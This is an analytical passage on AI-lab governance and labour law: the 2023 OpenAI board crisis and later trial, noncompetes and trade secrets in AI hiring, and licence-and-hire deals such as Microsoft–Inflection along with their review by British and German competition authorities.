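Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. He had not checked her accounts with several of the other people involved, because it did not occur to him. One allegation concerned whether an OpenAI model had gone through a safety review. Sutskever admitted he had only second-hand knowledge of this and had mistaken it for fact. He said he had since learned nothing that changed his view.

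The trial did not settle whether the directors had been right. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, 2026) or on whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties to the charity (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

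### Why the board lost

One explanation is that the threat to leave overrode a valid decision. If so, the directors would have reversed it because of the consequences, not because they had changed their minds about Altman. Toner's and Sutskever's testimony fits this well. Toner still described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever publicly expressed regret at the time, but at the trial he again defended his reasons for wanting Altman out.

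Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she still signed the letter demanding his return. So signing did not necessarily mean that someone thought the accusations were false.

Another explanation is that the board failed because it prepared poorly. It gave Murati less than a day's notice. In the first days it did not explain itself even to OpenAI's employees, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. Nadella said at the trial that he "never got clarity" about what Altman had done, and he called the directors' conduct "amateur city". A fuller explanation might have persuaded some staff to wait and made Microsoft less eager to side with Altman.

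By Friday night, many employees had already promised to resign, before they could know how little the board would later tell them. Even a perfect explanation from the board would have left the share sale in doubt. Better preparation by the board would probably have reduced the number of signatures on the employees' letter, but it is unclear whether that would have changed the outcome.

Others think the staff rightly stopped a mistaken board, but this is harder to support because the staff had not seen the evidence against Altman when they signed their letter. The letter attacked the board's competence and its handling of the dismissal, and Sutskever's testimony supports them on both points. The directors' motives may also have been mixed. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and Sutskever and Altman had discussed asking her to leave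 the board.

Whether the board should have dismissed Altman is a separate question. The directors had some reason to think that he was withholding information from them, since Toner and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on social media. Altman considered ChatGPT a research preview of existing technology and conceded that he had probably not emailed the board about it. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated the dismissal for the new board. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. On those findings, reasonable directors could have decided either way. OpenAI's later commercial success doesn't settle the question, because the directors' duty was to the mission rather than the share price.

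The evidence best fits a combination of the first two explanations. Poor preparation helped turn discontent into a nearly unanimous threat, and Microsoft's offer made that threat hard to resist even for directors who were willing to lose the company. The staff had good reason to complain about the process, but much less reason to insist that Altman return. A record of the directors' discussions between Monday, when they were ready to test whether the staff would really leave, and Tuesday night would show more clearly what changed the directors' minds, as would messages in which employees told one another why they were signing.

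The directors kept their plan secret so that Altman could not stop it, but this gave Microsoft, whose neutrality they needed most, only a few minutes' warning. Consulting Nadella a week earlier would have been risky, because he had worked closely with Altman for years and might well have told him. The directors would have needed an agreement, made long before the dispute, when nobody's job was at stake, on what Microsoft could do with OpenAI's staff and technology if the board ever dismissed the chief executive.

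## How employment law and contracts affect staff who want to leave

An agreement of that kind would have restrained Microsoft. A company can also put restraints into its own employees' contracts, but it can't keep an unwilling employee at work, because American and British courts do not order people to stay in a job. It can only delay a leaver's next job, limit what the leaver brings to it, or make leaving expensive. These measures lower L, the value of leaving, but they don't get the work done once a research team has resigned. A government can go further and limit where AI staff travel.

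### What a departing employee may take along

An engineer who moves to a rival may lawfully bring her skill, experience and general knowledge of the field, but not her old employer's files, source code or model weights. The difficult cases involve secrets she remembers, such as the mix of training data that fixed a failing training run. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because rivals don't know it, provided its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The information doesn't have to be in a document, so a memorised data mix can be a trade secret. But proving that she used something she remembered is much harder than finding a download in a server log.

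The Act also does not let a court simply stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions the court sets must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows. Courts applying state law have sometimes been stricter with departing staff. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a manager out of his new post at Quaker for about five months, because he could hardly avoid drawing on PepsiCo's secret plans. A California appeals court rejected this reasoning, known as inevitable disclosure, in 2002.

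Two lawsuits by xAI, Musk's AI company, show how much a case against departing staff depends on whether they took files. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped to train its chatbot, Grok. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025), xAI alleged that Li took trade secrets after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling $7 million of xAI stock. xAI also said that he had confessed in a handwritten note, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*.

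Within a week, the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), told Li to surrender his personal devices and accounts for up to 14 days. It also barred him from any generative AI role at a competitor, and from discussing generative AI with OpenAI's staff, suppliers or customers, until xAI, his former employer, confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession was gone. California bans noncompetes, but the order had much the same effect as one for the five weeks it was due to run.

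xAI's suit against OpenAI itself went badly. The same judge, Rita Lin, first dismissed it in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left for it at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI tried again, alleging that OpenAI had used Li's job interviews to draw out secrets. In June Lin dismissed the case for good. Asking a candidate about past projects is a routine part of hiring, she held, and treating it as an inducement to steal could expose any employer that did so (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). The litigator Sarah Tishler explained that xAI had to show that OpenAI "actually received and used" the secrets. Suspicious timing, aggressive recruiting and even downloaded files were not enough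 on their own, she said in comments collected in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*.

A trade-secret suit can remove one careless engineer from a departing group, but it does little to stop several hundred people who take nothing with them. It also rarely affects the firm that hires them, whose compute and money make the threat to leave credible. If that firm wants the technology as well as the people, it can avoid most of the legal risk by paying to license it.

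Hosts can still be sued over trade secrets. In April 2026 a federal judge in California barred an AI data company from using information it had allegedly obtained while interviewing and hiring a competitor's employee, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026). Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, is a much larger test, though it concerns hardware rather than AI models. Apple accuses OpenAI and two former Apple employees of using its secrets to develop consumer devices. A month after filing, Apple said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information.

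 Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* quotes the company as calling this "misappropriation at the organizational level".

About 400 people have moved from Apple to OpenAI. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said that hiring hundreds of a rival's employees is legal in California, but that OpenAI has a problem if those employees brought confidential documents and OpenAI is using them (Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026)).

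OpenAI countersued Apple on 27 November 2026, accusing it of encouraging staff to use personal devices and accounts for work and then obstructing them when they try to separate work from personal material on leaving. Almost anyone who leaves would then still have some Apple files. OpenAI calls this "a trap" that Apple can spring on a competitor, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). OpenAI also says that an employee who returned to Apple after six months took more than 100 confidential files. Apple denies the counterclaims, and its own case is due for trial in July 2027. If OpenAI is right about the trap, an employer could frighten staff out of leaving even where noncompetes are illegal.

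### Noncompetes and garden leave

A noncompete bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. It avoids these problems of proof because the employer only has to show where the person now works. Garden leave has a similar effect, but the person stays employed and salaried until the notice period ends.

In the earlier invented example, staff valued leaving at 85 and staying at 70. If a year's wait cut the value of leaving by a quarter, L would fall to about 64 and their threat to leave would no longer be credible. If they were on garden leave and valued the year's pay at 10, L would rise to about 74 and the threat would be credible again. Because garden leave pays staff while they wait, it is fairer to them than an unpaid noncompete but deters them less.

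A delay before staff can start a new job also changes what the board stands to lose. Microsoft's offer gave OpenAI's directors a reason to reconsider, because staff could have continued their work at Microsoft. That reason would have been weaker if they had been unable to start for a year. Enforcing the delay would still have been painful, because an employer can easily afford garden leave for one senior researcher but not for 97% of its staff. OpenAI would have had to take hundreds of people to court, or pay hundreds of salaries for no work, while its customers looked for another supplier.

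Whether an employer can use these clauses at all depends on where its staff work.

| Place | Can an employer enforce a noncompete? | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| California | No, with an exception for people who sell a business | None allowed |
| Florida | Yes | Four years under the 2025 law, for high earners |
| Britain | Yes, if it is reasonable | No fixed limit |
| US federal law | No general ban; regulators challenge particular contracts | Left to the states |

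California has refused to enforce most noncompetes since 1872. Two laws that took effect in January 2024 extended the ban. One makes a noncompete void in California wherever and whenever the employee signed it, and lets employees sue an employer that tries to enforce it. The other makes it unlawful to put one in a contract, and required employers to notify affected staff, including many who had already left, that their old clauses were void. An exception for the sale of a business lets a buyer require startup founders not to compete, but it doesn't cover an ordinary engineer who resigns.

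California's ban on non-compete agreements was still in place when Hines (2026) wrote in *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit* that an employee may join a direct competitor but may not take proprietary information along. Many of the leading American labs are based in California, so most of their staff can leave for a rival without waiting.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, tried to extend a similar freedom nationwide. On 23 April 2024, its commissioners voted 3–2 for a rule that would have banned most new and existing noncompetes from that September, according to Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Abandons Nationwide Noncompete Ban and Reverts to Targeted Enforcement*. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in August.

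The FTC, under new leadership, dropped its appeal over its national noncompete rule on 5 September 2025. Chairman Ferguson (2025) objected in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that the rule would have extinguished thirty million contracts and overridden the laws of all fifty states. The FTC now brings individual cases. It brought the first, against the pet-cremation company Gateway Services, the day before it dropped the appeal. Steptoe's *FTC Abandons National Noncompete Rule but Employer Compliance Risks Remain* treats that case as a sign of how the agency will proceed.

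Florida moved in the opposite direction with its CHOICE Act, in force since July 2025, which allows noncompetes and garden leave of up to four years for employees who earn more than twice the average wage in their county. The employer must give them at least seven days to consider the terms and tell them in writing that they may consult a lawyer. If the employer asks a court to stop someone from joining a rival, the court must issue a preliminary order, and the employee needs strong evidence to have it lifted. If an employee moved between Florida and California, courts in the two states could disagree about the same contract, so a long Florida clause may be harder to enforce than it looks.

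British courts enforce a noncompete if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, has used noncompetes. Some of its senior researchers faced a year of paid garden leave, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. One former employee called a year "forever in AI" and asked who would hire someone who could not start for that long. Google replied that its contracts were in line with the market and that it used noncompetes selectively. Some staff considered moving to California to escape the clauses, according to TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing*.

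The British government proposed a three-month limit on noncompetes in 2023 but did not legislate. In November 2025 a new government published a working paper with options ranging from a statutory time limit to a complete ban, and took comments until February 2026. The 2023 proposal left notice periods alone, so a three-month limit would not by itself shorten garden leave. An employer like DeepMind could respond by writing longer notice periods into its contracts.

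### How much noncompetes reduce movement

Ronald Gilson's 1999 article *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* made the best-known case that these laws matter. Gilson compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston, which had been its equal but fell behind. AnnaLee Saxenian, a scholar of regional economies, had attributed Silicon Valley's success to its open, job-hopping culture. Gilson argued that this culture had a legal cause. Massachusetts employers could enforce noncompetes but California employers could not, so engineers in California could change jobs and knowledge spread quickly between firms. The argument is plausible, but it compares only two places, which also differed in their industries, universities and sources of funding.

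*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), by Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming, uses a better test. In 1985 Michigan passed an antitrust law that repealed a number of statutes, including, apparently by accident, the state's ban on noncompetes. Employers had not lobbied for the change, so the legislature was probably not responding to a trend in job moves. Patents list both inventors and the companies that own their inventions, so the researchers could use them to see when an inventor had changed employer. Inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to states that still did not enforce noncompetes. The fall was steeper among inventors whose skills were specific to their firm or who worked in a narrow technical field.

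Researchers who train frontier models resemble those specialists, so noncompetes might hold them back more than the average worker. But the study measured people who changed jobs one at a time over several years, so it can't show whether a noncompete would stop a company's entire staff from leaving in a week, when each employee has hundreds of colleagues in the same position and a rich host has promised to help.

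Newer evidence suggests noncompetes discourage people from leaving even where the law restricts such clauses. In a 2026 chapter for the OECD, Andrews, Garnero and Holttinen surveyed workers and firms in 15 countries, not including the United States. Noncompetes covered between a fifth and a third of the workforce, and 5% of private-sector employees said one had stopped them from changing jobs. The clauses were about as common in countries with strict rules as in those with loose ones, partly because many firms and workers did not know the rules.

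Employers defend noncompetes as a way to protect secrets, but Andrews and colleagues cite two studies that weaken this defence. In a randomised trial, removing the clauses did not lead people to disclose more sensitive information, and another study found that state bans had not increased trade-secret litigation. Neither study concerned frontier AI, where one disclosed method can be worth far more than an ordinary company's customer list.

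### Unvested shares and retention pay

Californian companies can't use noncompetes, so they rely more on money to keep staff. An employee typically earns a grant of shares over four years, and gets nothing if they leave before the one-year mark, called the cliff. Suppose a researcher is granted $4 million of shares on these terms. She gets nothing if she leaves after 11 months, and $1 million after 12. If she leaves after 30 months, she keeps $2.5 million and forfeits $1.5 million, so a rival must offer at least $1.5 million extra to compensate her. Retention bonuses work similarly, and some contracts require people to repay a signing bonus if they leave early.

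Unvested shares make leaving more expensive but don't forbid it, so they work badly against a host with a lot of money. Microsoft, for example, had allowed for the cost of OpenAI staff's unvested shares. The restraint also weakens as shares vest. Li was able to sell $7 million of xAI stock before he left, according to the complaint. Going public makes selling easier for everyone, although a rising share price can also make unvested shares harder to give up.

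Competition for staff has weakened vesting terms. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI shortened its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in 2025, then abolished it for new employees that December. New recruits now begin to earn shares almost at once, so they can leave early without losing a year's worth.

Recent moves suggest that even large sums do little to keep staff. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, the startup Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, in the summer of 2026. She was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year and reportedly returned to OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Andrew Tulloch had left for Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz for OpenAI in January 2026. Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Meta spent heavily on recruits for its superintelligence group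 and soon lost several of them.

Axios found that researchers also wanted computing power, influence over what their company built, and freedom to choose their own technical approach. Some feared that AI would soon automate their work, which gave them a reason to sell their skills while they could. Retention pay can't easily ease that fear, because staff have to wait to receive it.

These famous cases may exaggerate how often ordinary staff move. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, gave broader figures in a 2025 report on technology workers. About 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. That ratio favors a young company that is hiring fast and has few people to lose, and the figures predate the 2026 moves. Still, DeepMind,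 which uses noncompetes in London, kept no more of its staff than Anthropic did in California, where noncompetes are banned.

### Agreements between firms not to hire

Employers can also restrain staff by agreeing not to hire each other's workers. A weaker version of these no-hire agreements only forbids each firm from approaching the other's staff. Workers don't sign these agreements and may never learn of them. In the survey by Andrews and colleagues, one in six employees said such a deal had stopped them from joining another firm.

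In September 2010 the US Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to cold-call one another's employees. The companies settled the same day and promised not to make such agreements for five years. Their staff then brought a class action on behalf of about 64,000 people, and Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel paid $415 million to end it. In 2016 the Department warned that it would treat such agreements as crimes unless they were reasonably necessary to a legitimate collaboration between the employers. AI labs therefore could not safely agree to stop hiring each other's researchers, even if they did it to keep staff from overturning board decisions by threatening to leave.

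The 2010 settlement did, however, leave room for a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a genuine collaboration. This could help an AI company whose main cloud supplier is also the company most likely to hire its staff. As a condition of their partnership, OpenAI might have asked Microsoft not to hire OpenAI employees for a year after OpenAI's board dismissed a chief executive. The clause would have to be narrow. In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), a California appeals court refused to enforce a no-hire term in a consulting contract because it covered even employees who had never worked for that client. A clause covering all 770 people at OpenAI might have failed for the same reason, but one limited to the researchers who worked closely with Microsoft would have had a better chance.

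### When leaving protects safety

The freedom that helped OpenAI's staff defeat their board has also helped people who thought an AI company was being reckless. A group of OpenAI employees founded Anthropic after leaving in 2020 and 2021 because they worried that the company was putting commercial products ahead of safety. A one-year noncompete would have stopped them from starting a rival for a year, and investors might have lost interest in the meantime. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lazzaro (2024) reported in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that he took up almost the same work at Anthropic within weeks. On DeepMind's strictest terms in London, he might have had to wait a year before starting.

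Brookings' *Researchers United?* takes this argument furthest. It calls the staff of AI labs society's first and last line of defence, because they understand the technology, are hard to replace, and can act faster than a legislature. It concedes that no single employee may be able to stop a dangerous release, and that others, often with similar ideas, will replace those who resign. It does not weigh the drawback that safety-minded staff who set up their own lab add another competitor to the race they were worried about.

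People who can leave safely may still be unable to say why they left. Kokotajlo said that when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a promise never to criticise it. He understood that he would lose his vested shares within 60 days if he refused. Departing employees ordinarily lose only shares they have not yet earned, but these terms threatened shares he had already earned. He still refused to sign. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI dismissed him just before his first shares were due to vest and offered him close to $1 million of equity if he signed its exit papers. He also refused. His account is one-sided, but Mowshowitz noted more than a week later that OpenAI had not disputed it. OpenAI promised to change its terms after the press published the documents.

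In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, six of them anonymous, asked the companies to give up such clauses and to let staff report risks to their boards, to regulators and to outside experts. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws covered only illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they feared were legal. They also asked that staff be free to publish confidential information if other channels failed. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected that such disclosures from frontier labs could themselves be dangerous. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, closes part of the gap in whistleblower law by protecting certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities.

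Such protection matters more if staff have serious doubts about what their employers are building. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many people at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others thought training should stop. If they threatened to leave, they would be pressing for more caution, whereas the OpenAI staff's threat in 2023 had the opposite effect. A noncompete would weaken their threat just as much. It might even stop someone who had been fired for raising concerns from joining a competitor. A former xAI engineer alleges in a lawsuit that he was fired for this reason, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

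Noncompetes would tend to hurt dissenters more than staff who leave en masse. People who resign over safety have mostly left alone or in small groups, so an employer can afford to sue each of them. Hundreds of people who leave together are much harder to sue, and their new employer may pay their legal bills. A no-hire clause that binds only the company's main partner would better address mass departures. It would have barred Microsoft from hiring OpenAI's staff in 2023 but left Leike free to join Anthropic.

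## Deals that hire the staff and license the technology

A firm that wants a rival's research team can pay the rival's board to let the team go. In a licence-and-hire deal, a large firm licenses a startup's technology and hires its founders and key staff without buying the company. The startup that made promises about the technology remains a separate company. People in the industry often call this an acqui-hire or a reverse acqui-hire. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia have all made such deals, or similar ones, since March 2024.

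### How the deal works and why each side wants it

The large firm agrees on a non-exclusive licence with the startup's board, which lets the firm use the technology while the startup still owns it and can license it to others. If the startup trains models, the licence can cover the weights as well as the code and patents. It also removes most of the legal risk for staff who move to the large firm, because their new employer already has the right to use what they know.

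The firm also offers jobs to the founders and the staff it wants. Each resigns and signs a new contract, often with shares in the firm to replace the ones they give up. The startup usually promises not to sue over the hiring.

The licence fee goes to the startup, which can pass it on to its shareholders. They receive roughly what a sale might have brought them, or part of it, and still own the startup. The startup then appoints new managers and looks for a business it can run without the people who left.

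The main attraction for the buyer is speed. Buying a large company may require months of review by competition authorities, while a licence and job offers can take effect within days. The buyer also avoids taking on products, debts and staff it doesn't want. The founders get access to a bigger employer's money and compute, and the investors get cash from a company that might otherwise have run out of money. Staff who receive no offer gain the least, since they keep their jobs at a company that has lost its leaders.

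The board is also under pressure because the founders can leave even if it refuses the deal. Suppose a startup is worth 500 with its team and 50 without it. If the team can walk out, as it can in California, a board that refuses may be left with a company worth 50. A licence fee of 100 would leave shareholders with 150, so the board should accept it, even though the company was worth 500 with its team.

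Buyers often pay more than that. The team can't lawfully take the weights and code, so a buyer that wants them needs the board's signature. The buyer may also value a promise not to sue. Founders usually own a large part of the startup and may want to raise money from the same investors again, so they have reasons to insist on a good price. But a founder whose new employer offers enough shares has less reason to care about the licence fee.

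### Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. Hoffman also sat on Microsoft's board, and Microsoft had already invested in the startup and lent it money. Inflection trained its own models and ran Pi, a chatbot designed as a friendly companion, but it had fallen behind larger rivals in attracting users.

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in Britain, later obtained the contracts and internal papers. Its *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) sets out the terms, but the published version omits the sums and the number of people.

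Microsoft offered jobs to all of Inflection's employees, and the vast majority accepted. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist. Microsoft paid a fee for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the day of signing. In return for a further payment, Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims against Microsoft over the hiring. Microsoft would not make the job offers until it had this waiver.

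Microsoft also increased its existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend it. In a transition agreement, Microsoft promised to lend back some of the engineers it had just hired to help Inflection's new staff.

Press reports at the time put the price at about $650 million, with roughly $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, confirmed only that the total was above €400 million (*Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany*, 2024). The CMA's total also included the line of credit, which the $650 million appears to omit.

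Inflection had worked with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave to build what it called one of the world's largest computing clusters, and the CMA found that Microsoft also acquired compute clusters as part of the wider transaction. Microsoft therefore ended up with the team, the right to use Inflection's models, and computing capacity. The same combination had made the threat to leave OpenAI so strong four months earlier, but this time Inflection's board had agreed to the departure.

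Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection was not an option because combining the two businesses would have brought no significant gains. It said it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want a second one, Pi's users or another trademark. Inflection said the deal let the team continue building consumer AI with Microsoft's money while the remaining company turned to selling AI to businesses. The CMA found these reasons broadly consistent with the evidence, though some of Microsoft's internal documents suggested additional motives, which the CMA withheld from the published decision.

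Inflection appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day of the announcement and a new management team two months later. It planned to sell other companies access to its latest model, Inflection 2.5, including through Microsoft's cloud. It kept Pi running but had other priorities. In August 2024 it said it would limit how many messages free users could send Pi, to reduce the strain on its chips, and would let them export their data.

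### Six later deals

Several other large firms soon made similar deals. The prices and staff numbers below come mostly from press reports, since the companies rarely published their terms.

| Startup and buyer | Date | Reported price | Who moved | What the buyer received | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adept, Amazon | June 2024 | About $330 million | The chief executive, other founders and most of the staff | A licence to its models and software for AI agents | A small company selling agents to businesses |
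| Character.AI, Google | August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff | A non-exclusive licence to its language models | The chatbot service and most of the staff |
| Covariant, Amazon | August 2024 | About $400 million | Three founders and about a quarter of the staff | A non-exclusive licence to its robotics models | A business selling software for warehouse robots |
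| Scale AI, Meta | June 2025 | $14.3 billion | The chief executive and a small group | A 49% stake without votes | The data-labelling business, with fewer orders from Meta's rivals |
| Windsurf, Google | July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and some researchers | A non-exclusive licence to some of its coding technology | The product and about 250 staff |
| Groq, Nvidia | December 2025 | About $20 billion | The founder and some 150 to 200 engineers | A non-exclusive licence to its chip technology | An independent company without much of its engineering team |

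Scale AI fits the definition least well, because Meta bought shares instead of a licence. Scale mainly prepares training data, and its customers included several of Meta's competitors. The shares Meta bought carried no votes, but customers such as Google still had reason to worry about sending their data to a company that a rival half owned.

OpenAI had planned to buy all of Windsurf for about $3 billion. When that plan collapsed, Google hired the company's leaders and left most employees behind. Within days Cognition, another AI coding company, bought what remained and promised that every employee would share in the proceeds and that their shares would vest at once. The remaining staff did better than they had first expected, but they depended on this second deal because Google's alone had given many of them little, and nobody was obliged to find another buyer.

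People hired through these deals are no more bound to stay than ordinary employees. Noam Shazeer, one of Character.AI's founders, was the most important hire in Google's $2.7 billion deal with the company, but by 2026 he had left Google for OpenAI.

### What happened to Inflection's commitments

Inflection was a public benefit corporation, so its directors had a duty to weigh a public purpose against profit. Microsoft is an ordinary company, and neither the licence nor the job offers transferred that duty to it. Suleyman had the duty as a director of Inflection but not in his work at Microsoft.

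Inflection's directors still had to honour the duty when they approved the deal, but under Delaware law, generally only shareholders holding at least 2% of a privately held public benefit corporation can sue to enforce it. Inflection's shareholders had joined in the waiver, which protected Microsoft from claims about the hiring. The waiver did not excuse every possible fault by Inflection's directors, but investors who had agreed to the deal had little reason to challenge it.

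Inflection had also made voluntary safety commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to test models internally and externally before release, to protect unreleased weights, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The promises covered future models more powerful than any then available. They were not contracts, and nobody could have sued Inflection or Microsoft for breaking them.

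Inflection's promises did not pass to Microsoft, but Microsoft had made the same promises itself. So had every other buyer in the table, including Nvidia, which joined a second group of signatories in September 2023. The loss was therefore smaller than it might look, and there is little sign that any particular safety test disappeared because the team changed employers. If the team had joined a firm that had promised nothing, it would have been free of even these modest commitments from its first day.

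In May 2024, two months after most of its staff had left, Inflection signed another set of voluntary commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. By then Inflection was turning to business customers, and the people who had built its models worked for Microsoft, which signed separately. A company that stops doing the work covered by such promises can still keep every one of them.

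Microsoft told the CMA that no agreement transferred the Pi service, its users or their data, so any promises about that data stayed with Inflection. This gave better protection than the safety commitments did, because the data had not moved.

### Why Britain treated the hiring as a merger

British merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities, and need not be a company. Microsoft argued that it had not acquired an enterprise. It had made separate offers to individuals, with no minimum number who had to accept, and some staff stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere. Inflection kept its products and could license its technology to anyone. Microsoft said it had taken the licence so that its new employees could use their know-how without a lawsuit, and that hiring other firms' staff was part of a free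 labour market.

The CMA relied on a distinction that the UK Supreme Court drew in 2015, in a case about the ferry company SeaFrance. A firm that buys equipment or hires workers separately on the market acquires "bare assets", which merger law does not cover. It acquires an enterprise if it gets more than it could have bought separately, and does so because the assets were already working together. Hiring a hundred engineers from a hundred companies would normally be ordinary growth, but hiring a hundred who already work together and bring their projects with them may count as acquiring an enterprise.

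The CMA decided that Inflection's team fell into the latter group. Microsoft got people with established projects and shared know-how who could start work on its products at once, and they continued at least the consumer side of Inflection's work. The CMA reasoned that technology in this field goes out of date quickly unless a skilled team keeps developing it, so the developers are the core of the business. It considered the staff and their know-how enough to support its decision without the compute clusters, though the licence strengthened the case. The employees had signed new contracts one by one, but this made no difference because the core of the team had still moved.

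The law firm Weil called this a significant expansion of how the CMA uses its powers, but noted that not every transfer of employees would qualify. The reasoning could also apply to a walkout that no board has approved. If hundreds of OpenAI's staff had joined Microsoft in November 2023, the CMA might have been able to review their move as a merger even without a licence. The CMA can generally do so for up to four months after a deal closes or its main facts become public. A review would have come too late to stop anyone from resigning that week, but the risk of one makes a large company's promise to hire everyone a little less certain.

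The deal also had to pass a size test. Inflection's British revenue was too low for one version of the test, so the CMA used another, which requires the merged businesses to supply at least 25% of some product and the merger to increase their share. The CMA measured share by visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft and Inflection together had 60–70% of them, but Inflection contributed no more than 5%. Most of the total came from ChatGPT. The CMA counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's because Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it material influence over OpenAI's policy.

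After establishing that it could review the deal, the CMA found that the deal did not threaten to lessen competition substantially. It cleared the deal on 4 September 2024, nearly six months after the announcement. Pi had few users and had not sustained its user growth. Its selling point was emotional intelligence, meaning warm and human responses, but competitors did not see this as a serious threat and could copy it if customers came to want it. Inflection's plans to supply models to businesses were at an early stage, and none of the potential customers that had considered Inflection found a reason to prefer it to established suppliers.

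Inflection's weakness counted against intervention, even though its team was valuable enough for Microsoft to pay hundreds of millions of dollars. Both can be true, because the team may have been worth far more with Microsoft's resources than on its own. But this means a large firm can often hire a struggling laboratory's staff without objection from a competition authority, and struggling laboratories are the most likely to agree to such a deal.

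The CMA opened five investigations into AI partnerships and deals from December 2023 onwards, according to Weil. The first, into Microsoft and OpenAI, followed Altman's dismissal and return and lasted 15 months. The CMA found that it had no jurisdiction in that case or in three others, which concerned Microsoft's deal with the French developer Mistral and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. It assessed the effect on competition only in the Inflection case. By March 2025 the British government was planning to consult on changes to the tests that had caused the most uncertainty, including the share-of-supply test.

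### Germany and the European Union

The German authority agreed with the CMA about what had happened, and considered hiring the staff and taking rights to the key technology a de facto takeover. Until the Inflection case, the authority had not thought it could deal with direct hiring under merger law, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection*.

Germany can review the purchase of a company with little revenue if the price exceeds €400 million and the company has substantial operations in Germany. Microsoft's deal with Inflection met the price threshold, but Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users, so the Bundeskartellamt closed its inquiry in November 2024 without examining the effect on competition. Its president, Andreas Mundt, said the authority could review such deals in future and prohibit them if necessary. He has since proposed lowering the threshold to €300 million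 and counting operations that a company might later have in Germany, according to the law firm Noerr. The second change would matter more for AI startups, which can be worth billions before they have many customers anywhere.

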